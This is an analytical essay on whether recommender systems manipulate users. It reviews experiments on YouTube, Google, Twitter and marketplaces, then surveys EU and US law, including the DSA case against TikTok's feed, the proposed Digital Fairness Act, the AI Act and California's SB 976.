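Many critics have accused YouTube of leading people towards extreme videos. Viewing records can't prove or disprove this, because they don't show what a person would have watched if she had behaved differently. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* by giving automated accounts the viewing histories of real people.

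They took 125 histories from a panel of American desktop users, including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others ignored the person's choices and followed rules: one always played the top recommendation beside the current video, one picked at random from that list, and one picked at random from the home page. The researchers scored each video by the politics of its channel and defined the user's preference as a difference:

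preference = partisanship of the real person's videos − partisanship of the rule-following account's videos

Under all three rules, accounts that left everything to YouTube watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people watched, and the gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. Real people sometimes watched several very partisan videos in a row and then went on to watch more. Accounts that had the same history but followed the recommendations did not go on to watch more, which suggests that the run of videos reflected a change in what the person wanted rather than an overreaction by the software.

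This is good evidence against the idea that passive viewers drift towards extremism by letting the next video play. It is weaker evidence that YouTube has no part in what partisans watch, because the real person saw recommendations too. Suppose a man watches 20 far-right videos out of 60, and the rule-following account watches 10. Subtracting one from the other attributes the extra 10 to his preferences. But he may have found most of his 20 by picking them out of YouTube's suggestions. If he would have found only 5 on a site with no suggestions, the recommender added 15. If he would have searched for and found 30, it reduced his total by 10. The experiment compares someone who chooses among recommendations with an account that follows them by rule. It can't show whether he would have watched fewer far-right videos without recommendations, because nobody can program an account to choose as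 he would have on a site without them.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues note other limits. YouTube changed its software in 2019 to reduce borderline content, so the results don't cover earlier years. The accounts also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the panel did not include viewing on phones.

### How far could a company move people?

All these methods estimate what a recommender does now. Regulators may also want to know what it could do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of this. Take every change a company could make to its software. For each one, work out how far each person's behaviour would move from what it is now, and average over everyone. The company's performative power is the largest of these averages:

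performative power = maximum over possible changes of the average distance between current and changed behaviour

If the marketplace could cut the kettle's sales from 200 to 40 by moving it to the fiftieth page, it has the power to change at least 160 purchases, even if it never uses that power. An investigator doesn't have to find the worst change the marketplace could make, because the effect of any one change gives a minimum for its power. She also doesn't have to know the company's objective or decide which market it competes in, which is often the hardest part of a competition case.

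The measure also bears on whether a recommender learns what people want or changes it. Hardt and colleagues show that a company with little performative power can do little better than predict people as they are, and that only a company with a lot of it stands to gain much from making people easier to predict. In their model, competition can remove this power entirely, because people can leave a company that makes demands on them if another offers an equally good service.

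In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) used a browser extension to measure the minimum size of search engines' effect. Over five months, 85 people used Google and Bing as usual while the extension randomly rearranged some of their results pages before they appeared. The researchers analysed 45,625 clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

| Change to the Google page | Clicks on Google's top result |
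|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Swapped with the second result | 24% |
| Swapped with the third result | about 16% |

The result itself stayed the same, so it lost clicks because of its position. The experiment also shows that Google's order contains information, since the result Google ranked first got more clicks in the top place than other results did when the extension put them there. The largest losses came from combining changes. On searches where Google shows a box of shopping offers, the top result got 66% fewer clicks when it was moved down one place on a page with the box and advertisements than when it stayed first on a page with neither.

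Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the example of a price-comparison site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, 70% of them while the site is among the top two results. If Google rearranges its results page in a way that reduces clicks on those two positions by about 53%, it can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's visitors.

The participants were people the researchers knew or contacted personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. However, the European Commission found a similar loss in Britain for a two-place demotion. A more basic assumption is that rearranging a page doesn't affect what people do in later searches. That is plausible for a few small swaps, but if Google made its results worse every day, users might learn to look further down or leave. An earlier test on Bing, cited in the Commission's case against Google, made the results so much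 worse that it had to stop after a week. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey by two of the same researchers, adds the condition that one person's behaviour mustn't affect another's. Otherwise, the effect of changing everyone's page together may differ from the sum of many small effects.

A company can have high performative power without manipulating anyone, just as a good doctor has a great deal of power over which pills her patients take without manipulating them. But the measure identifies companies that could manipulate many people if they chose to, so it is a sensible guide to where investigators should look first.

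### Separating what people see from how they respond

When someone shares more posts from a newspaper, either her feed has shown her more of them or she has become keener on the ones she sees. Luo and colleagues could tell these apart in their study of sleep reminders because the video app recorded everything it recommended. Outsiders usually see only how users responded. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) try to infer both what users were shown and how keen they were on it from public retweets.

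They studied Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022, following politicians and news outlets ("leaders") and several thousand people who retweeted them every month. Their model calculates expected retweets in two stages:

retweets = posts seen × share of those posts from a given leader × chance of retweeting that leader's post

Someone who sees 200 posts a month, 10% of them from one newspaper, and retweets 5% of the newspaper's posts she sees will retweet it once that month. The first two numbers describe exposure. The model assumes that people who retweet more also see more posts, and that a feed shows each person what similar users have shared, plus more from leaders, such as the newspaper, that post a lot. The third number describes engagement and depends on how often she retweeted that leader the month before. Six adjustable settings control the strength of these influences.

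Pisani and colleagues fitted the model's settings for each month. In 54 of 55 months, the model described people's retweets better than assuming they would repeat the previous month's. The exception was March 2020, when Italy went into lockdown. The researchers then changed the exposure settings to imitate a time-ordered feed and left the engagement settings unchanged. In the simulations, people each retweeted about 1.5 fewer posts a month but spread their retweets over more leaders, and the leaders' audiences overlapped more. Warning people in advance about misleading tactics, which works through engagement, reduced retweets by about as much but hardly changed the audiences. Even when only a tenth of users got the time-ordered feed, the audiences became less divided in 86% of simulations.

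An experiment that surveys individuals wouldn't detect separation between audiences, because it is a property of the whole network. Separation also differs from hostility, since audiences could overlap more without liking each other better. The experiment on X found no change in affective polarization when people switched to a chronological feed.

How well the model separates exposure from engagement depends on its assumptions. One retweet could come from 20 posts seen and a 5% chance of sharing each, or from 10 posts and a 10% chance. Retweets alone can't distinguish these cases, so the model relies on its formulas to do so. The model also rules out retweets of any leader whom a person didn't retweet the month before, and its time-ordered feed shows her only the leaders she did retweet, whereas a real one would show everyone she follows. The simulations are therefore a good way to choose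 which changes to test in a trial, but much weaker evidence of what a trial would find. Researchers could measure exposure instead of inferring it if X gave them records of what each user saw.

### When everyone gets the new ranking

A new ranking can have a different effect when a company gives it to everybody than it had in a test on a few people, for at least three reasons.

Small experiments can miss the effects of creators and sellers adapting to a new ranking. Hardt and colleagues mention video makers who change the length, type or description of their videos to rank higher. Suppose a new ranking gives long videos a 20% larger audience. While the site is testing it on 1% of viewers, a creator would gain only 0.2% by switching to long videos, so she won't bother. Once everyone has the new ranking, she would gain the full 20%, and short videos may nearly disappear. The experiment could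 not have shown this. Pisani and colleagues' simulations also leave out this kind of adaptation, since they hold fixed what the leaders post.

Users also influence one another, so an experiment can understate a ranking's effect. Suppose a calmer ranking cuts the number of angry posts in a person's feed from 30 in 100 to 20. People who see fewer angry posts pass fewer on, so their friends in the control group now see 27. The experiment records a difference of 7, although the ranking has cut the treated group's angry posts by 10 and might cut them further if nobody's friends were passing them on. With scarce goods, an experiment can instead overstate the effect. If a new ranking sends half of a travel site's customers to the best flats first, the control group finds those flats taken and books less. Part of the apparent gain is bookings that moved from one group to the other. Luo and colleagues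 also cite the "Music Lab" experiment of 2006, in which small social cues grew into arbitrary differences in what became popular, so even the direction of such effects can be hard to predict.

The remedy is to change the ranking for whole groups at once, as a dating app could do with separate cities. A marketplace could rank 40 product categories, such as kettles and lamps, by fit and leave another 40 unchanged. Sellers would have time to change their prices and descriptions, and the comparison would include the effects of those changes. The drawback is that comparing 80 categories gives a far less precise estimate than comparing millions of shoppers.

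Past exposure is harder to account for, because both groups have already had it. Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured how long it continues to affect YouTube's recommendations. When accounts with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost vanished from the list beside the video after about 30 videos. A few still appeared on the home page after 90, and they faded more slowly for accounts that had watched 120 far-right videos than for those that had watched 30. Past exposure may affect people for longer than it affects the software, and people may keep following accounts they found through a ranking, as users of X did.

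A platform could avoid this problem by assigning some new users to a simple ranking on the day they join and keeping them there, as Facebook does with its users who never see ads. After two years, it could compare them with people who joined at the same time and got the normal ranking. That would come closer than a short test to measuring the natural preference shift, though both groups would still have friends, newspapers and favourite singers that had adapted to the normal ranking.

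### What would turn an effect into evidence of manipulation?

Suppose the marketplace has done all this well and is confident that its ranking sells 30 more kettles than a ranking by fit would. It has then measured the ranking's influence on buyers. Whether that influence was manipulation depends on how the ranking produced the extra sales, which four kinds of evidence would help establish.

The first is what buyers believed and whether telling them the truth would have made a difference. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) show how to study beliefs in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*. On the film site MovieLens, they randomised which films each user was recommended and asked users what they expected of films they hadn't seen. The recommendations changed those expectations, which helped to explain what people then watched. That wouldn't have happened if recommendations had only made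 films easier to find, so they partly worked as information, which is closer to persuasion than to steering. The marketplace could also compare buyers' expectations with their later opinions. If the ranking makes people expect too much of the kettle, and explaining the ranking rule to a random half of them removes both the false expectation and the extra sales, that is strong evidence of trickery.

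Regret is a second kind. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), another study of Netflix, implies that a recommendation makes someone choose a film she likes less when the bonus it adds is larger than the gap between that film and her favorite. Suppose one film is worth 10 points to her, another is worth 8, and a recommendation adds 3. If Netflix recommends the second film, she watches it, because 8 + 3 is more than 10. If the bonus were only 1, she would watch the first. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) defines regret as what the user lost by following the recommendation, which would be 2 points here. Researchers in the field more often use the word for what the *platform* loses by recommending badly.

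Regret helps measure a platform's effect only when it is compared with a baseline. People would return some kettles however a marketplace ordered its list, so the marketplace is responsible only for the returns above that number. A mistaken recommendation can also cause regret without manipulating anyone, just as a friend can recommend a dull film in good faith.

The marketplace could also test whether the ranking exploits a weakness by checking whose behaviour it changes. It might give shoppers a short questionnaire about impulse buying before the test begins. If the ranking raised sales by 5% among careful shoppers and 40% among impulsive ones, and the impulsive ones regretted their purchases more, the marketplace would be profiting from their impulsiveness, even if it hadn't intended to. Without the regret, the same figures might only mean that impulsive people enjoy trying new things.

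A conflict of interest gives a company a motive to skew its rankings. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) cites an allegation that Apple reworked its App Store ranking so that a search for music apps put Apple Music first and Spotify 23rd. A motive doesn't prove that a company acted on it, but a marketplace's records could. Suppose the marketplace changes its commission on randomly chosen products. If a product rises in the list whenever its commission does, while its fit to buyers stays the same, then the ranking is serving the marketplace there rather than the buyer. On Klenk's account, that would be nearly enough to count as manipulation. On the trickery account, buyers would also have to be mistaken about why the product ranked so high.

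### Varying the words and the ranking separately

A seller's misleading description can also cause false beliefs and regret, and such descriptions are much older than ranking software. To find out how much the platform adds, an experimenter has to vary the description and the ranking independently.

Suppose the kettle's page has displayed "Only two left!" although the warehouse is full. The marketplace randomly divides shoppers into four equal groups. Two groups see the false claim and two see a plain description. Within each pair, one group gets the ranking by fit and the other gets the actual ranking.

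| Description | Ranking by fit | Actual ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 150 sold, 15 returned | 155 sold, 16 returned |
| "Only two left!" | 170 sold, 20 returned | 200 sold, 41 returned |

The actual ranking sells 5 more kettles than the ranking by fit when the description is plain, and 30 more when it includes the false claim. The claim adds 20 sales under the ranking by fit and 45 under the actual ranking. The seller's lie and the marketplace's ranking therefore produce 25 sales together that neither would produce alone, and it would be a mistake to give either one all the credit or blame for them.

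Those 25 sales suggest that the software has learned to show the kettle to people who are easily hurried. Showing the claim to more people would not explain most of the 25. Under the ranking by fit, the claim raises sales by about 13%. If it worked equally well on everyone, it would raise the 155 sales under the actual ranking to about 176, which is 24 fewer than the 200 observed. The returns are further evidence of this targeting. Of the 30 extra kettles that the actual ranking sells with the false claim, a net 21 come back, although the return rate for the whole group is only about 20%.

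For the test to work, the marketplace has to freeze its ranking software during the test and give it no information about which description each shopper will see. Otherwise the software would show the two descriptions to different kinds of people, a problem called divergent delivery that spoils many advertising tests. The test also has to be large, because with sales counts like these, chance alone would often produce a gap of 25. If ten times as many kettles sold in the same proportions, the gap would be 250, about three times its standard error.

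The test leaves no shopper worse off, because the seller was already making the false claim to everyone and the test removes it for half of them. On a feed, researchers could use a browser extension to show some people a calmly worded version of the same post, and vary its position separately. This is harder on dating apps, because a company shouldn't rewrite someone's profile without asking. It could invite users to write two profiles, one modest and one boastful, and show each to a random half of the people who see them under each ranking. Then it could ask couples who met whether the person was what they had expected.

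## Where do laws draw the line?

A consumer authority that suspects a marketplace of manipulation can rarely order a randomized experiment on shoppers, so lawmakers have written rules that require less proof. Some treat a ranked list like any other sales method, such as a shelf display or a brochure, while others impose duties that supermarkets don't have. The European Union has laws of both kinds and is considering more.

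### One law for shelves and screens

The EU's main law against dishonest selling is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which applies to both shops and websites. Each member country has to turn a directive into national law. The directive bans misleading and aggressive selling, as well as any other practice that falls below professional standards and is likely to distort the average consumer's decisions. The usual test is whether a practice is likely to make people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

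That test includes a baseline, but the word "likely" means that an authority doesn't have to measure the difference, and it generally doesn't have to prove that the trader meant to mislead anyone. The shop that labels a kettle "recommended" purely for profit could therefore break the directive if average buyers take the label as a judgement of quality and buy because of it. The seller who displays "Only two left!" when the warehouse is full would break it more clearly, as would a shopkeeper who told customers the same thing. The directive would be harder to apply to the toilet paper at Dominick's, where the researchers made it more difficult to compare sizes without telling shoppers anything false.

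Since 2022, the directive has also had two rules specifically about ranking. A marketplace that lets people search for different sellers' products must disclose the main parameters that determine the order of the results, and their relative importance. Traders who show search results must also disclose clearly when someone has paid for a higher place. Supermarkets have no equivalent duty to tell shoppers which manufacturers paid for shelf space at eye level.

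The general test is flexible but slow to apply. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* says addictive design can be unfair under the directive, but this always has to be assessed case by case. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* page says a 2024 review found that the EU's consumer laws had only partly achieved their aims. It also says that recommender systems, among other things, lead consumers into decisions against their own interests. That is too sweeping, because in Greminger's simulations, for example, Expedia's own ranking left customers slightly better off than random order did.

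### Duties that only platforms have

The Digital Services Act (DSA) treats ranking as something that needs rules of its own. It applies to online platforms, which publish material from their users, such as social networks and marketplaces with independent sellers. A shop that sells only its own kettles is not one. The DSA has four sets of rules that matter most here:

| Article | Who has to comply | Main requirement |
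|---|---|---|
| 25 | Online platforms, except small companies | Don't design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to decide freely |
| 27 | Online platforms, except small companies | Explain the main parameters of any recommender system, and any options for changing them |
| 34 and 35 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess the systemic risks of the service, including its recommender systems, and reduce them effectively |
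| 38 | The same large platforms and search engines | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling |

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act uses the word "manipulate" but doesn't define it. It also excludes anything that the unfair-practices directive or EU data protection law already covers. Most ways of manipulating a shopper are unfair commercial practices, so Article 25 has limited use in an online marketplace.

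Under Article 27, a company has to explain which criteria matter most and why, but it doesn't have to publish their weights. In the invented feed with the garden photograph and the complaint about cyclists, raising the weight of a reply from 2 to 5 reversed the order. A notice that the feed considers how likely the user is to like, reply to or hide a post would be accurate with either weight. Fuller disclosure has risks too, because in the model by Boleslavsky and colleagues, some buyers can lose when a shop announces its ranking rule.

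In Article 38, profiling means using personal data to predict characteristics such as someone's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed would meet the requirement, but the company can leave the profiled feed as the default. The option may also do little for people who have used a ranked feed for years. When Gauthier and colleagues switched such people to a chronological feed on X, their opinions hardly changed, perhaps because they still followed accounts that the ranking had led them to.

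Articles 34 and 35 differ most from the laws on ordinary selling. They require a large platform to study how its recommender system could affect elections, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being, while a supermarket does not have to study whether its layout makes customers overeat.

### The case against TikTok's feed

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission, which enforces these duties, announced preliminary findings that TikTok had breached both articles. The case concerns the For You feed, a continuous stream of videos that TikTok selects for each user. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with. It argues that this can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, and calls the result a "rabbit hole".

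The Commission alleges that TikTok didn't adequately assess how its recommendations lead people into rabbit holes, and that its measures against them don't work. In Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026), officials say that the "dispersion" techniques meant to vary the feed are ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. The Commission says this last problem occurs because the software prioritizes viewing time over a user's request to see less of something, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

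According to Martin, investigators advised by specialists in mental health and software design obtained TikTok's internal documents and examined roughly 20,000 videos. They chose videos that were legal and complied with TikTok's rules, including some from the "what I eat in a day" trend. Officials argue that hundreds or thousands of such videos in a row are harmful, even if a single one may be harmless. Laws that judge each video separately can't address this harm.

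The November findings are new because they concern mainly what the feed selects, not the features around it. Officials told journalists that EU regulators had never before directly challenged the engagement-based recommendation system of a major social media platform, but this is true only in this narrow sense. In February, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) had already listed the "highly personalised recommender system" among TikTok's addictive features, alongside infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* reports that the Commission wanted TikTok to adapt that system too.

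TikTok's own documents support part of the case. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's published risk assessment for 2025, in which the company acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeatedly watching permitted videos may harm their well-being. But TikTok rates these risks together with others, such as dangerous challenges, in a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks". It rates the risk remaining after its safeguards as "Medium", without making clear how much of that risk comes from the recommender.

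Isola also points out that TikTok supports this rating with figures on videos it removed for breaking its rules. Dispersion is meant for videos that don't break the rules, so those figures can't show whether someone still sees a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok measures its user controls by how many people use them, which doesn't show whether the controls change the feed.

The Commission doesn't have to prove that the feed made anyone ill, because the alleged breaches are failures to assess and reduce a risk. It therefore avoids the hardest question about baselines, which is what would have happened without the feed. A teenager who watches many videos about sadness may have been sad already, and might have searched for them on a site without recommendations. The Commission is keeping its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders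 to judge how much difference the feed makes.

TikTok may have better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. According to the report, TikTok made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of users. The group included a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. One death can't show what the changes would have prevented. But if TikTok chose the group at random, its records could show how much the changes reduced repetition and whether users who got them fared better. The records would also show that the company knew how to test whether its safeguards worked.

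The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. Viewing time is a poor guide to what people want when they linger over things that upset them. Milli and colleagues found a similar problem on X, where engagement-based ranking promoted political posts that users said they didn't want. But most people seldom tell an app what they want, so a feed that ignores viewing time might serve them worse in other ways. TikTok could test this by removing the signal for a random half of adult users and asking both groups about their feeds and their mood some months later.

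A TikTok spokesperson called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresented how the platform works, Bot Mutiny reports. The spokesperson also said that TikTok gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. TikTok can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides whether TikTok broke the law. If it confirms the findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Companies can also settle such cases with binding promises, as TikTok did in December 2025 in a dispute about advertising transparency.

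### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November, five days after the TikTok announcement, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. It is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions and could change any part of it. As drafted, it would apply twelve months after it enters into force.

The Digital Fairness Act would replace the whole Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, for trade in shops as well as online, so *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) calls its title a misnomer. The Act would be a regulation, which applies directly in every member country without national laws to implement it. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) considers enforcement the more important reason for choosing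 a regulation over a directive. The Commission wants to handle some large cross-border cases itself, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, and it can enforce only rules that apply directly.

Much of the old law would survive, but an added chapter on digital fairness would make several practices easier to prosecute. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their behaviour. It resembles Article 25 of the DSA but would cover every trader with a website or app, including shops that sell only their own products. A blacklist would ban certain dark patterns in all circumstances. Dark patterns are designs that push people into decisions they wouldn't otherwise make. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) mentions false claims that a product is almost sold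 out. An authority would then only have to show that the product was well stocked, without arguing about what the average shopper would have done.

The Commission says it wants to protect consumers equally online and offline, but its proposal would treat the two settings differently in one respect. A website that arranged its toilet paper to make sizes hard to compare might break Article 10, while a supermarket that made people walk 16 feet to compare them would face only the general rules. The Commission could also add to the digital part of the blacklist by itself, but not to the rest. Sibony and colleagues criticise this and want it to be able to update the whole list, so that the law doesn't depend on the technology a trader uses.

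The proposed rules on personalised ads and prices are narrower than they may sound. Article 12 would ban ads based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses especially sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions. Personality is not on the list of sensitive data, so a retailer could still show different make-up ads to introverts and extraverts. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission's preferred option had included a wider ban on ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't include it.

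Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Calo's florist, who charges a woman more after she fights with her husband, might escape this ban. Under the draft, circumstances can make anyone vulnerable, but only if they are grave enough to impair the person's judgement, and the florist would have to know about them.

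### Does the proposal cover ranking?

Several parts of the proposal could apply to recommender systems. Since it keeps the substance of the old directive, the duties to explain search rankings and disclose paid placements should continue. Article 3 would also make clear that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision. An authority could then argue that a free feed had unfairly distorted a user's decision to keep scrolling, even though she spent only time, not money. Courts might have to settle whether the order of posts is part of an "interface" under Article 10.

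Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for using an app many days in a row, and certain interactions with AI. Companies would mainly have to let people turn such features off. But none of these features determines which video comes next. Someone who disabled autoplay and endless scrolling could still get the videos in the same order, but would have to tap to see each one.

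Another proposal, the KIDS Act of September 2026, addresses ranking more directly. It would bar platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals. Officials say the TikTok investigation inspired this rule. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that create legal duties.

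### Who has to turn it off?

Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the blacklist but argues the proposal leaves users to protect themselves from features designed to hold their attention. She compares the off switch to cookie banners, which have given people years of confusing choices. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn off such features by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

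In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to have to opt in. This figure doesn't measure public opinion, because people who answer consultations tend to have strong views and it leaves out those who opposed any action. A better guide would be an experiment that randomly assigned half of users to start with autoplay on and half with it off, and let everyone change the setting with one tap. If most people in each half kept the setting they started with, the default would matter far more than the ability to change it. Asking them later how they had wanted to spend their time would help show which default served them better.

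Domínguez de Olazábal also fears that companies could use the switch as a defence. She wants the text to clarify that letting people turn off a manipulative feature doesn't necessarily make it lawful.

The Commission estimates that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 per EU resident. The estimate for lost time depends on how long people would otherwise have spent on their phones and whether they regard the extra time as lost.

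Before the proposal appeared, Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that the EU doesn't need it because existing law already addresses these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. They are right that there is some overlap, since false claims about stock were already illegal and the Commission is using the DSA against TikTok's feed. In February 2026, the Commission also opened a DSA case against the online shop Shein over the risks of rewarding customers' activity with points, as DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) reports.

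Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but argues that it has spread anyway because regulators have to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that such designs are a predictable result of businesses that depend on engagement. If so, punishing individual tricks will leave companies with a reason to invent others. The industry's argument is therefore stronger against the parts of the proposal that repeat old bans than against the blacklist, which would make those bans quicker to enforce.

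### The AI Act's higher threshold

The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. It forbids AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. This ban applies only when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation.

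Ranking software that learns from users' behaviour can count as an AI system, but ordinary commercial ranking will rarely meet all these conditions. A buyer misled into choosing the wrong kettle hasn't suffered significant harm. A feed that worsened someone's eating disorder would have caused significant harm, but an authority would still have to show that the feed used a manipulative technique, and predicting what the person will watch may not count as one. The Act's preamble states that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not harmful manipulation in themselves. The ban therefore applies to extreme cases and leaves ordinary ones to consumer law.

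### Is a feed a mirror?

In the United States, companies can challenge limits on ranking as violations of their freedom of speech. Meta, TikTok and YouTube challenged California's SB 976 on these grounds. The law bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds" (personalised streams based on a user's past behaviour) without verifiable parental consent. It also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day and turns personalisation off by default. From 2027, companies will have to assess whether a user is a minor.

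On 5 August 2026, the federal judge Edward Davila refused to block key parts of the law while the case continues, because he thought the companies were unlikely to win. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains his reasoning. The companies relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions about what content to allow as protected expression. Davila agreed that removing posts about self-harm expresses a value judgement. But a platform shows someone cat videos because software predicts that she will watch them, not because the company favours cat videos. He called such a feed "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

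This is partly right as a description of how ranking works. In the model that Zielnicki and colleagues built for Netflix, about half of a recommendation's apparent effect came from choosing people who were already more likely to watch the title. But a company also decides which responses to count and how much weight to give them, so the same interests can produce very different feeds.

Feeds can also change the interests they are supposed to reflect. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, switching to X's ranked feed changed both whom people followed and some of their opinions. The experiment studied adults using X's 2023 feed, so it can't show what TikTok does to teenagers. Comparing a feed to a mirror is also an awkward way to defend California's law, because the state would have less reason to restrict a feed that only reflected children's interests.

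The legal question, however, is only whether a feed is the company's own speech. A feed could change people's interests without expressing any view of the company's, just as the layout at Dominick's changed what shoppers bought without conveying an opinion about toilet paper. Davila's conclusion about speech can therefore be right even if "mirror" poorly describes what feeds do to people. It also means that a common defence of feeds, that they simply give people what they want, works against the companies, because the more a feed does this, the harder it is to call it the company's own speech.

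Davila's distinction would be harder to apply to a feed that ranked posts by more than engagement. A platform that adopted one of the rankings Stray and colleagues tested, which promoted compassion or moved insults down, would be making a judgement about how people ought to talk to each other. By his reasoning, it might have a stronger claim to constitutional protection than a platform that ranked only by what keeps people watching.
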